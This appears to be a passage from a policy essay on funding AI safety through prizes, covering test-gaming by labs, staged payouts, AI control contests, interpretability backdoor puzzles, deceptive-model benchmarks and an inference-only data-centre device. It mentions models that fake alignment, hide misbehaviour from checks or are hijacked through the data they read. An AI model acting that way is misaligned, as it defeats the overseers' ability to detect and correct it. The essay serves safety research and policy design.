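| 2 | 36% | 99% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | Almost 100% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 28% |

Retries raise a safe entry's chance of passing a little and an unsafe entry's chance a lot. With enough retries, the unsafe share of passing entries approaches 30 percent, the same share the sponsor would get by picking entries at random.

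A bigger prize makes retries more attractive. With $80 billion at stake, a 20 percent chance of passing is worth $16 billion, so an unsafe lab would keep entering even if each attempt cost several billion. With $10 million at stake, the same chance is worth $2 million, which might not cover the cost of entering. In the three-lab example where skipping safeguards gives a lab an even chance of winning the market, no prize is large enough once an unsafe lab has a two-thirds chance of fooling the judges, which it reaches with five attempts at 20 percent each.

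Real attempts wouldn't be independent. If the test always missed the same flaw, a lab could win on its first try, and if it always caught the flaw, entering the same model again would be pointless. A lab that failed would instead change the model until it passed, which would sometimes remove the flaw and sometimes only hide it.

A large prize would also pay for a lot of work aimed at passing the test. Suppose this work halves the share of unsafe entries that the test catches, from 80 to 40 percent. Then 18 unsafe entries pass on the first attempt alongside the 63 safe ones, and the unsafe share is again 22 percent. With five attempts at this lower catch rate, it is almost 30 percent. The lab might move people from its safety team to this work, since they would know best what the judges were looking for.

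Paying the first lab to pass could make the problem even worse, because labs that skip safeguards will tend to enter early. If half of the early entries were unsafe, 18 percent of those that passed the original test on the first attempt would be unsafe.

### Making the test harder to beat

The sponsor could require entries to pass two tests that make mistakes independently, which would cut the unsafe share from 9 to 2 percent but reject 19 percent of the safe entries. If a model could detect both tests equally well, their mistakes would not be independent, and the improvement would be smaller.

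Secret tests are harder to prepare for. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition found that scores on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, which suggests that secrecy has some effect. But a rejected lab can't easily challenge a test it hasn't seen, and each use of the test reveals something about it. The judges would also need to run the test either on the lab's computers, where the lab might learn the questions, or on their own, where a thief might steal the model.

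Limiting entries would bring the unsafe share back towards 9 percent. A safe lab would then have a 10 percent chance of losing the prize through bad luck, and it might release the model anyway. A lab can also rehearse privately as often as it likes, so a limit works best when the tests are secret.

The sponsor could instead take a deposit and keep it if the entry fails. For an $80 billion prize, a $20 billion deposit would wipe out the expected gain from an entry with a 20 percent chance of passing, but would reduce the expected gain from one with a 90 percent chance by only $2 billion. This would discourage a lab that knew its system was unsafe, but not one that mistakenly believed its system was safe. Not every lab could afford a $20 billion deposit.

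Judges should have no stake in the result, which excludes many of the people best able to judge. Experts in frontier AI often work for a lab, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The sponsor could pay judges well and bar them from the industry for a few years, but it would then have fewer candidates. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. They would need enough staff to finish on time. Under OpenAI's June framework, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. A prize sponsor should instead pay nothing until the judges have finished.

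### Holding back the money

The sponsor could spread its decision over three years, paying a quarter of the $80 billion when a system passed the test and another quarter after each year without a serious incident. A safe winner would eventually receive the full amount, though at Gan's discount rate the wait would cost it about $3.5 billion. If an unsafe winner had a 50% chance of an incident each year, and lost all remaining payments after the first incident, it could expect only $37.5 billion. Paying in stages would therefore make the prize less attractive to unsafe labs even if the test didn't improve.

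Paying in stages also lets the sponsor withhold later payments if the lab stops cooperating with auditors. But it creates four decisions to dispute instead of one, possibly under different governments.

Much of the dispute would be over what counts as an incident. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. With $60 billion outstanding, a lab would argue for a narrow definition and be tempted to keep quiet about borderline cases. Under the contract, the lab could lose a small part of the money for an incident it reported promptly and all of it for one it concealed. The sponsor would then need records the lab couldn't alter, which OpenAI's September guidelines already recommend for its agents.

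Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if something stops it or the model abandons it. Under this rule, a prize sponsor could react before anyone was hurt. But the lab would also have a reason not to search hard for attempts, so outsiders would have to do some of the searching.

It is much easier for the trustees to withhold money than to reclaim it after paying it. The winner may have spent it on computers or passed it to shareholders, and a court case could take years.

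Both methods work best for harm that a company can survive. If a lab's agents broke into another business, the sponsor could cancel a payment and the lab could compensate the victim. Mowshowitz distinguishes damage that OpenAI could easily pay for from damage that has no limit, and he would accept some of the first kind if OpenAI did pay for it. A disaster costing $8 trillion would be a hundred times larger than the prize, so the victims would bear almost all of the loss even if the sponsor recovered every dollar of the prize.

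After the worst kind of catastrophe, there might be no court, sponsor or company to pay. The threat of losing the money also wouldn't make a lab much more careful beforehand. If a lab already expects a catastrophe to destroy everything it owns, the loss of another $60 billion hardly adds to its reasons for caution.

Held-back money could still help prevent such a catastrophe if smaller failures came first and cost the lab enough to make it change course. Sol misbehaved openly enough for this to work. If a model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, the lab might collect every payment.

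## Prizes for safety tools instead of for the first lab

A sponsor could avoid many of these judging problems by paying for a safety tool instead of a safe AI system. A judge can decide whether a device detects secret training without predicting how the world's most powerful AI will behave.

### What judges can check

In a July 2026 post, Delaney goes through the main fields of AI safety, looking for places where a judge could easily recognise success.

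| Field | What a prize might ask for | How well it suits a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the use of computing power | A device that limits a data centre to running finished models | Best, because engineers can write down what it must do |
| AI control | A weak model that catches a stronger one misbehaving | Fairly well, because judges can count the catches |
| Interpretability | The hidden trigger in a model that someone has tampered with | Well for some puzzles |
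| Alignment | A general solution | Doubtful, because nobody can specify one in enough detail |
| Policy | The best project of the year | Poorly, because success is a matter of opinion |

AI control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. For a control prize, the organisers would train a strong model to misbehave, and each entrant would build a supervisor from a weaker model. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the bad actions within a fixed computing budget. This would give a clear score, but a model that became deceptive on its own might behave quite differently from one trained to misbehave.

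The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a $50,000 prize in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Entrants had to work out the hidden trigger in a model the organisers had tampered with. Entries were easy to judge because the organisers had planted the trigger themselves, but for flaws that arise by accident there is no known answer to check entries against. Delaney also warns that interpretability changes direction quickly, so a prize for one technique could be out of date in a year.

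A grand prize for "solving alignment" might be worth billions of dollars, and a diverse panel of researchers would have to agree with great confidence that someone had done it. Delaney doubts this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

One reader of the post suggested waiting to reward work whose value is hard to judge at the time. Ten juries, one a year, would look back at each year from 2027 onwards, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most in the year under review to make things go well. Covering ten years this way would cost $1 billion. Waiting would give the juries better evidence, but most people need an income while they work, and a one in a thousand chance of a prize in 2035 doesn't provide one.

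Delaney thinks waiting also has a financial advantage, because a donor whose investments are growing quickly could pay out more than twice as much later as it could give in grants now. The same reader pointed out that this helps only if the donor expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone doubles their money in a year, $2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than $1 million today.

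Prizes encourage secrecy, which can lead several teams to waste months on the same dead end. Delaney therefore suggests smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, if the team shares what it found.

### Finding people to enter

Replying to Delaney, a commenter named Austin argued that people who like prizes underestimate "deal flow", meaning a steady supply of good entrants. He thinks organisers have to seek out these people, make it easy for them to take part and give them quick feedback, and that a large prize matters much less. His evidence is that the blog Astral Codex Ten finds excellent writers through its book review contest, whereas some essay contests with very large prizes run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy "weren't that good".

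This is one person's impression. By contrast, *Pulling on AI safety with money* counts a contest by the same grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, as a success, with 150 good entries for about $100,000. But Austin is probably right about the fields where prizes look most promising. The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Doubling the prize money wouldn't help much if most of the engineers who could win had never heard of the problem.

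Many of those engineers work in other industries. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, wants to recruit data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, specialists in high-frequency trading hardware and independent hackers. Someone with a good job at a trading firm is unlikely to give it up for a chance at a prize. A sponsor might have more success lending that person equipment and paying for six months of work, with the prize as a reason to finish.

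Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige. That seems right for the first year or two, before anyone has a reason to be proud of winning it.

### A billion dollars for a missing question

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests far larger rewards, of millions or billions of dollars, for major safety breakthroughs, for example in interpretability. The aim is to make safety research as lucrative as making models more capable. The paper offers this as one idea in a short list and doesn't design a prize.

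Their paper also notes that interpretability researchers need to examine and change a model's internals, and that safety researchers outside the labs often lack the computers to run the largest models. In theory, anyone could compete for a billion-dollar prize for explaining how a frontier model works, but a lab could refuse to let outsiders study its model. The sponsor would need to arrange access first.

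Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked into a very large alignment prize in autumn 2022. Its researcher spent about 16 hours on the question and was mildly excited about such a prize, but only if somebody ran it especially well. The main obstacle was the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question", meaning a problem that outsiders could work on, that mattered enough to justify the money, and that someone could clearly show they had solved. Alignment researchers didn't agree on which questions were most important.

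The cost estimates were very rough. The researcher guessed that the seven Millennium Prizes in mathematics had drawn 7 million hours of work over about 20 years, and that a decent alignment prize might draw one-fortieth as much:

| Hours of research | Cost per hour with a $1 billion prize | Cost per hour with a $100 million prize that draws the same interest |
|---|---|---|
| 175,000 (the middle guess) | $5,700 | $570 |
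| 1.75 million (a 5 percent chance) | $570 | $57 |

At $570 an hour, one person working full time would cost more than $1.1 million a year. For that money, a sponsor could hire very good people and know what they were working on. But the sponsor pays the $1 billion prize only if someone wins, and that would be a low price for a real solution to alignment. The researcher later doubted the comparison with the Millennium Prizes, which benefit from their standing among mathematicians.

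*Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes a way to find the missing questions. A funder would spend a few million dollars collecting possible goals and having safety researchers price each one, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers and economists would then work out which goals a contract could specify. One of the essay's examples is $1.2 billion for automatically tracing the circuits inside a model. The essay estimates, with an AI model's help, that planners spent $1 million to $2 million designing the 2009 vaccine commitment, or about a tenth of a percent of its value.

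This seems a sensible way to spend a few million dollars. It might also show that the goals the experts value most are ones nobody can specify.

### What earlier contests produced

The contests held so far were much smaller. SafeBench offered $250,000 for benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure AI risks or help reduce them. It drew nearly 100 entries, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

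One of the top winners, Cybench, uses 40 professional-level tasks to test how well models can hack. By the time it won, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to evaluate frontier models. Another winner, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of models, each with one aligned model and one that only pretends to be aligned. Because researchers know which is which, they can check whether a method for examining a model's internals identifies the pretender. Interpretability research usually lacks known answers like these, although here too somebody made the deceptive models on purpose.

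The competition paid about $31,000 per winning benchmark, which looks like excellent value, but it isn't clear how much of the work happened because of the prize. The Center for AI Safety opened the competition in March 2024 and accepted entries until February 2025. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) notes that the company had released its winning benchmark, AgentDojo, the year before. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through the data it reads, and many people wanted such a test regardless of the prize. The prize may mainly have drawn attention to good work that was already under way.

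Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest awarded prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 for essays on the risks of advanced AI (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Essays may change how a funder thinks, but they are not safety tools that can be installed in a data centre.

These contests show that modest prizes can attract useful entries when the work is cheap. They are weak evidence that modest prizes would work for hardware, because a graduate student can write a benchmark on a laptop, while some racks of AI servers cost more than $3 million, according to the Institute for Progress.

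### A worked example: the inference-only data centre

Delaney's most concrete suggestion is an advance market commitment for devices that let a data centre run finished models (inference) but not train new ones. A government might want such devices if labs agreed to pause training but needed to keep serving their customers.

The device would rely on a difference in how servers communicate when training a model and when running it. During training, racks of servers constantly exchange large updates to the model, while a rack answering questions mostly takes in and sends out text. This difference is why *Chip Use Verification*, a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips.

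Suppose the device caps each rack at 10 megabytes a second. A rack serving 10,000 people at once needs only 2 megabytes a second if it sends each person 50 word fragments a second at 4 bytes per fragment. Sending one uncompressed update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. The cap would be a nuisance for services that handle a lot of video.

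A cap alone may not slow training enough, so the device also has to help inspectors check what the computers are doing. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to a record of its computations in advance, and the inspectors check a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

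1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one record in 10,000 is false, inspectors who check 30,000 random records have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. In a data centre that answers a billion requests a day, that is 0.003 percent of the daily total. This check would miss computations that were never recorded, so inspectors also need to know roughly how much work the computers did in total.

**The standard.** A foundation with $600 million could set these requirements:

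- The fastest training that skilled attackers can manage on the protected racks is a hundred times slower than normal.
- The device reduces the amount of ordinary work the racks can do by no more than 5 percent.
- Inspectors learn whether the operator broke the rules, but don't see the model or its users' conversations.
- Technicians can fit the device to racks that are already in use.

The first requirement is the hardest. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives three thresholds, and meeting any one would probably be enough against current training methods: accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation, wiping the memory every few minutes, or checking outputs so closely that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could hide anything. Its author at first knew of no prototype that met any of them, but later expected some within months.

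Testing of each design would begin with a month of ordinary work on a small cluster, so that nobody could win with a device that blocked everything. Attackers who controlled everything except the device would then have three months to train a model. If they succeeded, the designers could fix the flaw, but a new team of attackers would test the revised version. Designs that survived would run for six months in a working data centre before subsidised sales began.

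The Institute for Progress proposes a test in which teams with their own small computing clusters make mock agreements about how to use them. A team would win money by breaking its agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The prize money makes the test more realistic because it gives teams a reason to cheat, as they would have in real life.

**The quantity and price.** The commitment would cover 10,000 devices, one per rack:

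| Payment | Terms | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A $3 million rack for each of ten teams | $30 million |
| Prototype prizes | $20 million for each of the first three designs to pass | $60 million |
| Guaranteed order | 1,000 devices at $50,000 each, for public data centres | $50 million |
| Subsidised sales | Buyers pay $10,000 and the foundation adds $40,000, for the next 9,000 devices | $360 million |
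| Attackers | $5 million for each new way to beat a device | $50 million |
| Testing | Judges, electricity and test sites | $50 million |

After that, the winners would have to sell the device for no more than $25,000, less than 1 percent of the price of the rack.

Suppose each device costs $20,000 to make and three winners share the sales equally. Each winner earns $100 million above its manufacturing costs, plus the $20 million prize. A team with a one in three chance of winning could therefore justify spending up to $40 million on development. If the team expected no sales beyond the guaranteed order, it could justify only $10 million, even though the foundation's contract would be the same.

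If no design passed, the foundation would lose at most $130 million and would still own ten racks. If three designs passed but nobody bought any beyond the guaranteed order, it would spend up to $240 million.

### Safety tools that speed up AI

A prize for safety can still make AI more capable. Three of the eight SafeBench winners measure skills that would be dangerous if misused: two kinds of hacking, and finding mistakes in biology lab protocols. A lab can use these tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it can also train models to score higher on them. Rethink Priorities also worried that a famous prize would interest talented people in advanced AI, and that some of them would make it more powerful. Its researcher wasn't sure how to prevent this.

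Even a tool that only improves safety may encourage a lab to go faster. In Gan's model, labs respond to extra safety work by doing more capability research, though the risk still falls overall. A good supervisor for untrustworthy AI models might have the same effect, since it would make a lab more willing to use them.

This objection applies less to the inference-only device, because its purpose is to stop training. But the foundation would pay attackers to find ways of training with very little communication, which could help labs that want to spread their training over many distant sites. The foundation could keep those results confidential and share them only with the device's designers.

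### When the labs' own models enter

AI can now do some of this research. The Institute for Progress describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This was only one project with two people, but the problem had a score that the models could keep trying to raise, which also makes it suitable for a prize.

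So the easier a prize is to judge, the more likely a lab is to win it with its own model. A lab might also use an unreleased model, while outsiders could use only what they could rent. The world would still get the safety result, and the sponsor might not care who produced it. But the prize would no longer bring new people into the field, and the money would go to companies that hardly need it. Such prizes would also reward capability indirectly, because the lab with the best model would win the most.

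Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to work done outside the frontier labs, partly because academics and charities are more motivated by cash than the labs are. A sponsor could enforce this by checking who employs the entrants, but it would be harder to find out which models they had used. Outsiders have a better chance with hardware, because even if a model helps design a device, someone still has to build it, fit it to a rack and test whether it resists physical tampering.

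### Buying a tool that nobody uses

Labs and governments adopted Cybench readily because it gave them information they wanted and didn't restrict their work. A device that stops a lab from training does restrict its work. In the example of three labs competing for a $400 billion market, a month's lead was worth almost $7 billion to a lab, so a $40,000 discount on each device would be irrelevant to its decision to adopt them.

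Cankaya points out that verification can have commercial uses, such as proving to customers that an AI service is running the model they paid for. This use might sell a few thousand devices, but these customers don't need the device to prevent training, so a company would probably buy a simpler version without the cap.

The Institute for Progress wants industry and government to go further and build a whole data centre that outsiders can verify. Prizes might produce good components without showing that they work together at an acceptable cost. Such a data centre would also let operators see the device in use before trusting it with their own computers.

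Demand would come mainly from a law or an international agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries could verify that data centres follow agreed rules within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Under the draft treaty article, operators would have to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors couldn't adequately verify. An operator would gladly pay $25,000 for a device that let a $3 million rack keep running.

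Governments may be reluctant to sign such an agreement until they know the device works, and companies may be reluctant to develop it until governments have signed. The foundation could break this deadlock with its guaranteed order, which would pay for the first thousand devices before there is a treaty. If the treaty never came, however, those devices would be in public data centres that probably weren't training frontier models.
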